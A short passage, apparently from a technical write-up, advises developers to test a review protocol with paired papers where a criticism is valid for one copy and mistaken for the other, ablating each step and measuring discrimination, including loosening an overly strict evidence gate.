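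Developers can test the protocol with the paired design described earlier, in which the same criticism is valid for one copy of a paper and mistaken for the other. They should run it with each step removed in turn and measure discrimination each time. If removing the evidence gate raises discrimination, as it would for reviewer B, the gate is probably rejecting too many good answers, and they should change it to accept more kinds of evidence.
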